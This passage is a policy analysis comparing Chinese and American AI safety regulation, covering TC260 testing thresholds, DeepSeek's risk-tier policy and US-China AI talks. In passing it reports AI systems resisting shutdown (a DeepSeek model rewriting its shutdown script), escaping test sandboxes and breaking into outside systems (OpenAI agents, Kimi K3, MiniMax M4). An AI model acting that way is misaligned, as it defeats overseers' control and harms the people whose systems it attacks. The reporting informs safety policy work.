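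The Measures are binding. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a safety assessment and register with the CAC, and in practice this covers nearly every public chatbot. But the Measures themselves contain hardly any numbers. TC260 supplied them in February 2024, in a technical document called *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which it later turned into a national standard. The process goes roughly like this:

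1. The company samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. Staff then inspect at least 4,000 random items from the collected data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable.
2. The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers 31 listed risks.
3. It puts at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
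4. It tests refusals with two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of those it should.
5. It submits the results to the provincial office of the CAC, which can test the model itself before the national office decides.

The second refusal test stops a company from passing with a model that declines even slightly sensitive questions. The bank of questions that the model should answer must include some on Chinese politics, history and ethnic groups, the topics on which a cautious developer would be most inclined to make it refuse.

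The 31 risks on the regulators' list fall into five groups. Eight are breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting terrorism or spreading false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five concern business misconduct, including theft of trade secrets, and seven concern the rights of individuals, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccuracy and unreliability in fields like medicine, where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

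A 90% pass mark is reasonable for most of these, but it would be too low for weapons, since a model could give a terrorist useful help with one question in ten and still pass. Under the general provisions of the TC260 document, companies should watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons, but the provisions include no test for any of this. So China requires far more testing before a public release than American law does, but mostly for different dangers.

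TC260's standard is officially only "recommended", but companies can't realistically ignore it, because they need the CAC's approval to launch and the CAC judges their assessments against the standard. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed registration. New York's new registry is similar in form, but developers there register to tell the state that they exist, whereas registration in China works more like a licence, which President Trump's June 2026 order rules out.

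### Labels, companions and enforcement

Since September 2025, China has required providers to label AI-generated content in two ways. They must put a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider, and add a visible or audible one where people might mistake the content for something real. Online platforms must check for the hidden label when users upload files. A mandatory technical standard sets out the labels' format.

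California passed a similar law in 2024, the AI Transparency Act, which requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer users the option of a visible one. The CAC published its draft labeling rules on 14 September 2024, and Governor Newsom signed California's Act five days later. Drafters on each side could have followed the other's work, but China's deepfake regulation had already required labels since January 2023, so China need not have borrowed the idea from California.

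It is harder to tell whether China's rules on humanlike companions follow American ones. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality and form emotional ties with users. The draft told providers to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over when a user talks about suicide. Two months earlier, California had enacted a law on companion chatbots that requires break reminders every three hours for children and a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Chinese officials may well have read the California law, but nothing so far shows that they based the draft on it. The two texts set different break intervals, and China has had its own rules limiting children's hours of online gaming since 2007.

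Enforcement often comes in campaigns. The CAC reported that the first stage of a 2025 campaign led to action against more than 3,500 AI products and the removal of about 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) finds that enforcement intensified in 2026, driven by the labelling requirements and by new rules for particular sectors. No American AI regulator enforces rules on a similar scale. But these figures are weak evidence of how China would enforce a rule on dangerous capabilities, because finding out whether a model can help design a pathogen is much harder than spotting a missing label and takes specialists weeks of testing.

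### Severe risks appear mostly in guidance

China's main document on catastrophic risk is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which has had three versions in three years. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the framework a "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. Version 1.0, published in September 2024, divided risks into those inherent in the technology, such as flawed models and bad data, and those that come from its use. It combined government oversight with industry self-regulation and public scrutiny, according to SESEC's English text, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2025). It already covered weapons and loss of control, but only briefly, among many other concerns.

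TC260 published Version 2.0 of its framework in September 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers it a significant evolution in the risks covered, which include the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The same report notes that Version 2.0 adds a risk-grading scheme for regulators in each sector to adapt. TC260 also made preventing loss of control one of its governance principles (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025).

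TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September. In the preface, the committee warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction might escape human foresight and control. An appendix of about 14 pages in the English text covers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. But the section on principles still makes innovation the first priority. The warning about self-improvement could appear almost unchanged in an American company's safety policy. The priority on innovation is closer to the Trump administration's thinking than to California's.

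None of the three versions is binding. An interviewer on state television asked Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, how companies could be expected to follow a document without legal force. He replied that regulators can still measure companies against it, according to 华侨网's transcript, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The 31 risks show how this might work. They went from a technical document to a national standard while the CAC was already using them to approve chatbots. TC260 could do the same for biological risks, but it hasn't yet.

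An official quoted in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, said that companies are meant to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results, and regulators to carry out spot checks. Another official, Wang Zhiwei of a CAC technical centre, said that China still needed to develop routine professional testing to detect poisoned training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure how well a model's guardrails work.

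The national emergency plan has more authority, but it is aimed at officials. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a revised plan in February 2025 that lists AI safety among the things the government must prepare for. The plan gives ministries and local governments a reason to monitor AI risks and organise a response, but it doesn't tell developers such as DeepSeek or Alibaba what to test. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* treats the emergency system as a basis for possible duties on developers, including compulsory safety policies.

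In July 2026 a research centre under MIIT began recruiting companies and experts to build the ministry's own AI safety benchmark (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). It will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 risks in five categories. TC260's list has the same totals, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the benchmark reuses that list, it will measure chatbots' behaviour more thoroughly but add little on weapons or loss of control. For now it is a testing project and creates no obligations.

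Courts have given some guidance on who pays when AI causes harm. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI company to pay 10,000 yuan because its service had generated images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court criticised the company for having no complaints channel, risk warnings or clear labels. In a later case, a chatbot had given a user false information about a university. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the user's claim and held that the provider was liable only if it had been at fault. These judgments don't strictly bind other courts, but if liability depends on reasonable precautions, a company that ignored TC260's guidance might find it hard to defend itself after an accident.

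### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese companies made safety promises well before they published detailed policies. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed an industry alliance's commitments on safety teams, red-team testing and transparency. Zhipu AI had gone further that May at a summit in Seoul, where it joined American and European companies in promising to publish a frontier safety policy. By late 2025, neither Zhipu nor DeepSeek nor Alibaba had published one.

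In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing company that works on AI safety, published the first detailed Chinese framework for managing frontier AI risks. It uses "red lines" for dangers that a developer must not accept and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The laboratory then tested leading Chinese and foreign models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between models. Some crossed yellow lines, but none crossed a red one. So China had the expertise for an American-style safety policy in 2025, but the companies with the most popular models hadn't used it in public.

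Some safety testing in China probably went undisclosed. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relay a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek evaluated frontier risks without releasing the results. They link such secrecy to Beijing's cautious attitude. If they are right, counting published policies understates how much safety work Chinese companies do, and American companies' habit of publishing their worries could be harder for Chinese companies to adopt than the tests themselves.

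DeepSeek became much more open in late 2026, starting when it commissioned an outside evaluation of its V4 Pro model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, that DeepSeek could not revise them, and that the fee didn't depend on the outcome. DeepSeek still chose and paid the evaluator, just as the companies that signed the White House Accord will choose and pay their auditors.

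Then, on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each of these, DeepSeek compares a new model with models that already exist, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a detailed Chinese report:

- **L1** models pose less risk than the strongest model whose weights are already public. After the usual assessment, DeepSeek may release their weights.
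- **L2** models match or exceed that model but are below the frontier. DeepSeek must analyse how close they come to its red lines, apply stricter safeguards, and get approval from a new ethics committee.
- **L3** models match or exceed the frontier. DeepSeek won't release their weights unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red line.

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can download and run them without the filters on its website. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that every model DeepSeek plans to release this way must therefore be tested without those filters. This is sensible because the main danger of open weights is that nobody can recall them.

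Because the tiers depend on what other developers have released, the limit rises whenever a competitor publishes a more dangerous model. A model that DeepSeek would have classed as L2 in January might be L1 by June without having become any safer. Releasing it arguably adds little danger if criminals can already download something worse, but if every developer reasons this way, they can all become steadily less careful while still following their own policies.

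DeepSeek's policy is the kind of document that California's SB 53 requires, but its wording is closer to that of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | EU code of practice | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the danger | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk | Systemic risk |
| Risks covered | Help with weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight; loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
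| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 | New models, in tiers relative to existing ones |
| What the public sees | The company's framework | A summary, where necessary | A summary, and a model card with each release |
| After release | Reports to the state, normally within 15 days | Reports to the EU, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | DeepSeek monitors public reports and takes feedback |
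| Force | Law | Voluntary way to comply with a law | Company policy |

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the four European risks, which match DeepSeek's almost exactly, apart from the radiological and nuclear ones. The match on harmful manipulation is telling because SB 53's definition of catastrophe leaves it out. DeepSeek also treats risk as the product of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and the resources it can use, as the EU code does. One such match could be chance, since researchers in many countries worry about the same things, but several together suggest that someone at DeepSeek consulted the European text.

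DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to follow it. The AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer models in Europe, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026, four months before the policy appeared. The likeness might therefore come from DeepSeek complying with foreign law, with no Chinese regulator involved.

Other parts appear to come from Chinese sources. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia had already used red lines and paired biological with chemical risks. DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members, the same minimum set by China's 2023 rules on ethics reviews in science. Seven is an arbitrary number, so the match is good evidence that DeepSeek based the committee on domestic law.

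American companies may still have had some indirect influence. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frontier safety policies before the EU wrote its code, and the code calls for much the same kind of document. The practice could then have reached Hangzhou through the EU code. That would be a form of diffusion, but from American companies rather than American law.

Nobody outside DeepSeek can make it follow its AI risk management policy. Liu Xiaojie, who reported on the policy for the business newspaper Yicai, doubts whether companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek's ethics committee won't necessarily help, because its members come from the company's management, legal, product and other teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary, so the company decides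 whether to consult them.

DeepSeek isn't the only Chinese developer becoming more careful. When MiniMax unveiled its M4 model, it kept some capabilities out of the public version and said it would offer them only to a limited group of Chinese research institutions. In MiniMax's tests, M4 had broken published cryptographic schemes and attacked the company's infrastructure. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) describes these events and says that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have reportedly announced new restrictions too. The article appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper that presents the changes as proof of Chinese responsibility, so its praise calls for some skepticism. MiniMax's account of M4 suggests a simpler explanation. Chinese models had become dangerous enough to frighten their makers, who would then have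 had reason to adopt precautions without copying American ones.

### The duties side by side

China has incident reporting requirements somewhat like those in the American state laws. Under the chatbot rules, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Since November 2025, a separate regulation has required network operators to report fairly serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour. New York's law allows 72 hours. But a Chinese developer that caught a model deceiving its testers might not have to report it under either rule if the model produced no illegal content and no network was breached.

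The comparison below covers duties in American federal and state measures, including voluntary ones. "Same" means both countries ask companies to do essentially the same thing, and "similar" means the purpose, scope or legal force differs. "Absent" means China has no specific rule containing the duty.

| American duty | Closest Chinese rule or practice | Likeness | Evidence that China borrowed it from the United States |
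|---|---|---|---|
| Put hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio (California) | Binding labelling rules, which also cover text | Same | None; earlier Chinese rules already required labels |
| Register with a government office (New York) | Binding registration, which works like a licence | Similar | None; China's registry is older |
| Test models before release (June 2026 order, voluntary) | Binding tests, mostly of content | Similar | None; China's tests are older |
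| Report serious incidents (California, New York) | Binding reports of illegal content and cybersecurity incidents | Similar | None; the triggers and deadlines differ |
| Assess risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control (California, New York) | TC260's framework, which isn't binding | Similar | None direct; the same concerns are common internationally |
| Accept outside checks (White House Accord, voluntary) | Third-party checks in Framework 3.0, not binding; DeepSeek's commissioned evaluation | Similar | None; Framework 3.0 came out 15 days before the Accord |
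| Remind users of companion chatbots to take breaks (California) | The CAC's December 2025 draft | Similar | Possible from the dates, but China's gaming rules are an equally good explanation |
| Publish a frontier safety policy (California, New York) | No legal duty; DeepSeek publishes a summary by choice | Absent | No rule to compare; DeepSeek's wording points to the EU |
| Apply heavier duties above 10^26 operations (California, New York) | The chatbot rules depend on public use, not computing power | Absent | None |
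| Assess catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models (California) | The chatbot rules exempt internal use | Absent | None |
| Protect employees who report AI dangers (California) | No specific duty in the AI rules | Absent | None |

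## Arguments about whether China would follow American regulation

No Chinese AI rule so far is clearly based on an American one. But the United States has never had a binding federal statute on frontier models, so nobody has seen how China would react to one. Predictions have to rest on China's motives, institutions and past behaviour. Some people look at these and expect China to follow an American law, while others expect it to hold back and overtake the United States. Some also argue that American legislators should act without waiting to find out.

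### The argument that China would follow

The optimists start from three premises. China's leaders fear an AI disaster, their regulators have the power to make companies prepare for one, and California, New York and the European Union have already written rules that China could copy. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, give evidence for all three, although they are recommending a policy to Beijing rather than predicting what it will do. They first presented the work at a machine-learning workshop as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. (James Zhang, the first-named author, is not the legal scholar Zhang who writes on Chinese AI law.)

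There is evidence that the Party's top leaders fear AI's risks. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should build systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". In July 2026 he said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. Chinese leaders have self-interested reasons to mean this, since an AI-assisted epidemic would kill Chinese people too and could threaten the Party's hold on power.

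Despite these speeches, Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that officials haven't pressed them very hard on safety. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis could find published safety results for only 31 of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only nine models had results out by launch day. Some companies may have tested in private. Zhang and colleagues also cite an Asia Society analysis which found that Beijing's main worry about AI is control of information.

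Chinese officials move quickly once a danger becomes concrete. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's cyber emergency centre warned that it might misread an instruction and delete someone's emails or production data, and regulators soon restricted it in state-owned companies and government agencies. In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. Officials' fear seems real, but it probably takes an incident for them to make a rule.

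On regulators' powers, Zhang and colleagues have a specific proposal. A Chinese chatbot provider already has to hand over documents and pass tests before a public launch, and they would add something to each step:

1. The documents would include a frontier safety policy. It would name several levels of dangerous capability beyond what the company's current model can do, and the safeguards the company would apply at each.
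2. The tests would cover catastrophic risks. Regulators could use the test suite that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already run on leading models.

Regulators could let companies choose their own danger levels, as California does, or set them centrally. Neither option would require a new agency. The proposal also fits China's Emergency Response Law, which divides emergency management into four phases: prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. A safety policy belongs to prevention and a capability test to monitoring, so an official could present both as ordinary emergency planning without mentioning California.

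A regulator who can check a chatbot's answers about Chinese history may not be able to judge whether a model would help to build a pathogen. Sheehan gives some grounds for optimism, noting that Chinese regulators knew little about how algorithms worked when they started questioning developers in 2022 but have learned a lot from years of reviewing test results. More expertise wouldn't fix a gap in the registry, which covers only services offered to the public. A company could lose control of a model during internal testing, before it had to register anything.

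Existing safety policies have also been tested less than the optimists suggest. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, but nobody has shown that a policy prevented a catastrophe, and companies have broken or loosened their promises. Eight of the 20 companies that promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish a policy hadn't done so, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, citing collective action problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that governments should make such policies binding. Binding policies would help with broken promises, but they concede that a policy works only against dangers that somebody has foreseen and can measure.

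If all three premises are true, they show that China could require frontier safety policies and has reason to, but not that it would be following the United States. With the motive, the powers and a text to copy, China wouldn't have to wait for Congress to act. It has been in roughly that position since 2025, when the EU finished its code and California passed its law, and it still hasn't required a frontier safety policy.

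China's capacity to regulate and its stated aims are poor predictors of when it will regulate. China had binding chatbot rules in force less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. TC260 told companies to watch for self-replication and help with biological weapons in February 2024, but 34 months later China has no binding test for either. The same regulators had the same powers in both cases, but they acted faster on chatbots because chatbots were an immediate threat to censorship. The State Council also included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but China had no national AI law in November 2026, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes.

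DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 supports one part of the optimists' case and weakens the other. It shows that a leading Chinese developer can write an American-style safety policy without a regulator forcing it to. However, the policy refers to red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), and nothing in the policy points to an American law. DeepSeek also had its own safety problem to address, since Concordia had reported about a week earlier that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them.

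DeepSeek may have followed the example of American companies. 刘 describes its policy alongside the training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in November. But DeepSeek published the 12-page policy only three days after Anthropic's announcement, which was hardly enough time to write it and design an ethics committee.

DeepSeek's policy might still lead to a Chinese mandate, because regulators find it easier to require something that a leading company already does. California required safety policies two years after Anthropic published the first one. But a Chinese mandate might well not require publication, and companies could then file their policies with the CAC and show the public very little. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore nonprofit, points out that American companies publish risk reports partly to help with fundraising. DIGITIMES reports that Chinese companies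 keep quiet to protect market confidence. DeepSeek's policy calls for written records before the company releases the weights of its most capable models, but Yicai Global describes these records as internal.

If the United States passed a federal AI law, Chinese companies could accept a similar burden without giving their main rivals an advantage. Whether Chinese officials saw it that way would depend on what other measures came with the law. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. The state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The charge had some basis, because in the essay Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, as Stan (2026)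 reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. A law that mainly restricted American companies would be harder to dismiss as aimed at China.

China also wants to write rules for other countries. Its market regulator says the country has led work on 78 international AI standards, including 29 on general matters such as data governance and security (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). Officials could still borrow American ideas, but this ambition gives them a reason not to acknowledge the source.

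### The argument that regulation forfeits the lead

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that one danger of regulation was that "you slow down American industry" and let China or somebody else get ahead, though he also proposed licences for the most powerful models. President Trump went further and cancelled his May 2026 order because he wanted to protect the American lead. He repeated the point to reporters in Ireland in September, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", though he allowed that "we can put guardrails" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

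Competition with China counts against an American AI law only if four things are true: Chinese developers escape a similar burden, the law noticeably slows American developers, the delay causes the United States to lose its lead, and losing the lead is worse than the harm the law would have prevented.

Chinese developers are regulated too. By Sheehan's count, China has issued more than half a dozen binding national AI regulations since it began in 2021, and for several years its rules have been the most burdensome in the world. Someone who fears losing the race could rightly point out that these rules apply mainly to what chatbots tell the public, so an American law that held up training would cause a delay that no Chinese company faces. But neither the state laws nor the June order holds up training.

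How much a law slows developers depends on what it requires, and China's experience gives some support to the worry that regulation will slow them. Sheehan writes that the 2023 testing rules left some companies waiting months for approval, and that others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial applications. American requirements are much lighter. The longest delay in the June order is 30 days of government access, which is voluntary. If it delayed every American release by the full 30 days, the American lead in released models would shrink by 30 days, or about a third of the roughly three-month lead that one American AI executive estimated in 2025. That loss would matter, but it wouldn't grow with each new model unless a rule also slowed research, because researchers would keep working on the next model during the wait.

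Sheehan's main evidence is that China narrowed the American lead in AI after its chatbot rules took effect in 2023. At the time, China's best models were far behind and the gap looked likely to grow. Chinese researchers put it at two or three years or more. Within two years, Chinese companies were competing with American ones on capability. These estimates are impressions rather than measurements, but a country can evidently regulate AI heavily and still gain ground.

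This doesn't show that regulation is harmless, and Sheehan explicitly says that it didn't cause China to catch up. One problem is that Beijing chose when to be strict. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in which China's leaders favour growth when they feel technologically weak and reassert control when they feel strong. Strict rules and a strong industry will therefore tend to appear together even if the rules do some damage. The 2023 rules fit this pattern. They were a softened version of the CAC's draft, and the companies that caught up had worked under them.

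Accounts of Chinese companies' success also omit the companies that abandoned generative AI. And catching up is easier than leading, since a follower can study what the leader has published. Chinese companies might have caught up sooner with less regulation, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

Sheehan thinks that capital, talent and computing power matter far more than policy. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies like Alibaba have the engineers to build at scale. American companies have much more money and many more chips, which he says helped them regain some of their advantage in the year to June 2026. If he's right, a duty to report incidents within 72 hours won't make a country lose the race. His evidence refutes the claim that a country that regulates must fall behind, but it can't show whether a reporting duty slows a country slightly,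 because differences in capital, talent and computing power would hide so small an effect.

The design of regulation also matters. China wrote narrow rules quickly and left many details to technical standards that companies helped to shape, an approach that officials call "small, fast, flexible". Sheehan warns that other designs could create a lot of paperwork for American companies without making anyone safer.

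Whether losing the lead would be worse than an accident is still an open question. Trump suggested in September that winning would help to deal with AI's risks. A lead could give American developers time for safety work, if they used it for that, but it doesn't protect against their own mistakes. In July 2026, when OpenAI was at the frontier, its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

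### The argument that China's response shouldn't decide the matter

A law that makes an American company's model less likely to harm Americans makes them safer whether or not Beijing acts. *Regulate or Compete?* (2023), a newsletter post written with the help of Simeon Campos and Henry Papadatos, argued that AI's risks justified guardrails even if they slowed innovation somewhat. The argument relied partly on a wide American lead that has since narrowed, but the domestic benefits of guardrails don't depend on that lead.

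The post also gives examples of safety rules that led to useful inventions without other countries having to pass the same laws. American car regulations encouraged airbags and antilock brakes. In 1974 Congress limited cardholders' liability for credit card fraud. Payment networks could no longer pass on the losses, so they built one of the first commercial neural networks to detect fraud.

The law has to work, and one like California's SB 53 will achieve little if the company's own policy is weak. Even then, reporting duties would show legislators what goes wrong inside AI companies, which could help them write better rules later. *Regulate or Compete?* argues for starting with audits and transparency for this reason, and expects them to have little effect on the pace of research.

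Safeguards can also get in the way of people defending themselves. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face investigated the July break-in with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the forensic work. Legislators could reduce this domestic drawback by giving trusted defenders wider access.

The argument has more serious problems when risks cross borders, though how serious depends on the type of risk. With accidents, every careless developer adds to the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers create 60 units of accident risk and Chinese developers create 40. An American law that halved the American share would leave a total of 70 units. If China copied the law, the total would fall to 50, so the American law alone would achieve most of the possible reduction. It would increase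 the total risk only if it pushed the Chinese share from 40 units to more than 70, perhaps by driving business to less careful companies.

The risk of deliberate misuse doesn't add up in this way, because an attacker needs help from only one capable model. If an attacker can get the same help with a pathogen from a freely downloadable Chinese model, safeguards on American models make little difference. Those safeguards still delay misuse while American models are well ahead of anything an attacker can download, but the delay gets shorter as the gap narrows. China's response to American regulation therefore matters a great deal for this risk.

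Each government has reason to worry about the other country's models. In August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. An American law that made those models harder to misuse would protect Chinese networks too, even if Beijing did nothing in return.

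So the case for the United States acting alone is good for rules about how American companies contain and secure their own models, but much weaker for rules meant to keep weapons knowledge from criminals, who can use models from any country.

### How likely each response is

The percentages here are rough judgements of what China would do over the next three years if Congress passed a binding AI law in 2027 that resembled California's, without new chip controls. There are too few comparable cases to calculate them.

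China is very unlikely (less than 5%) to copy American AI regulation wholesale. It already has a registry and its own tests, and it has usually left out the parts of foreign laws that let outsiders check the government. According to Caixin, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's main planning agency, said in November 2026 that the country would speed up a comprehensive AI law and draw on its own experience of governing AI. It would justify raising the estimate sharply if a draft of that law included the 10^26 threshold, a requirement to publish safety policies, and protection for employees who report dangers.

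Selective borrowing has about an even chance. China's record with privacy, cars and export controls suggests a higher figure, but the lack of any clear American borrowing in its AI rules so far suggests a lower one. China would most likely borrow danger levels, tests for weapons-related abilities and a form for reporting incidents such as a model deceiving its testers. The industry ministry's planned safety benchmark, which Chen describes, could provide evidence. If the ministry added weapons tests soon after an American law required them, and its experts discussed the American tests in print, borrowing would be the best explanation. If it added them before Congress acted, China would have adopted them independently.

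The remaining chance, a little under half, is that China makes no response traceable to the American law. It could still require frontier safety policies because of DeepSeek's example or an accident at home, which would ease Washington's worry about competition as much as copying Congress would. American legislators should worry about China having no comparable rule. That would become more likely if Chinese companies fell further behind and Beijing loosened its rules to help them, or if Congress tied its safety law to new limits on chips. A serious accident involving a Chinese model would make it much less likely.

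## What the two governments have agreed in AI talks since 2023

American and Chinese officials have held only two publicly known sessions on AI, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York in September 2026. The two presidents reached the other agreements at summits that covered many subjects besides AI.

The main evidence for what happened at these meetings is the readouts, the summaries that each government writes for itself and that can omit anything it finds awkward. A commitment that appears in both readouts is fairly firm. If it appears in only one, the other government may never have agreed to it, or may want room to change its mind.

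### The first talks, in Woodside and Geneva

In early November 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for a shared scientific understanding of the risks from frontier AI. Two weeks later, on 15 November, President Biden and President Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments should hold bilateral talks on AI safety. Camp and Bachman (2025) describe what followed in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia.

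Officials took six months to arrange the first session, which was held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to *AI dialogue between China, US to be held in Geneva* (Mo, 2024), China announced that the two sides would discuss the technological risks of AI, global governance and any other issues that concerned either side.

The American delegation came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent officials from its foreign and science ministries, its main planning agency, a Communist Party foreign affairs office, the CAC and MIIT. The talks therefore included the people who would have to carry out any convergence.

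The talks don't seem to have got far. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" but also raised China's "misuse of AI" in its readout. In its own readout, China criticised American "restrictions and pressures", which Camp and Bachman take to mean export controls on chips. China also wanted the United Nations to lead on global AI governance, while the American readout didn't mention the UN. The Biden administration left office without holding a second session.

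The two countries cooperated more easily at the UN. In March 2024 China was one of 123 co-sponsors of an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States backed a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries use AI. General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, which probably made these easier to support.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, discussed AI risk with Xi in Beijing in late August 2024, but the American readout listed no result on AI. On 16 November, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their readouts, and it is still the firmest thing the two countries have said together about AI.

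The statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, so it would allow AI to analyse radar data, suggest targets or warn a president that missiles were on their way. A human would formally be in control even with only five minutes to act on a mistaken AI warning.

The agreement also required little of the United States, which had made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022. China's commitment was new. American officials had hoped for it as an early result of the Geneva talks, according to Camp and Bachman, but getting it took another six months. The two governments therefore took a year after Woodside to agree on one sentence, even though neither had any reason to want the danger it addressed.

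The sentence applies to armed forces and did not require any AI developer in either country to test a model or publish a document.

### Eighteen months without an agreement on AI

Three months after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Camp and Bachman found that his administration had not said whether it would continue the talks. Xi mentioned AI as a promising field for cooperation when he met Trump in Busan that October, but their truce covered tariffs and rare earths, and no AI session followed.

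The two governments next reached an agreement on AI in May 2026, a year and a half after Lima. Officials didn't hold another known session on AI until September, 28 months after Geneva. In the meantime, DeepSeek's R1 reached the frontier, California passed its safety law and China rewrote its framework for severe risks. The rules are changing too fast for such infrequent talks to do much to shape them.

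### Beijing, May 2026

On 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI. He was particularly worried about non-state actors, such as criminals or terrorists, getting hold of the strongest models. Anthropic had recently withheld a powerful model, Mythos, from public release so that hackers couldn't exploit it.

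China confirmed part of this the following Tuesday. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. He didn't repeat the word "protocol".

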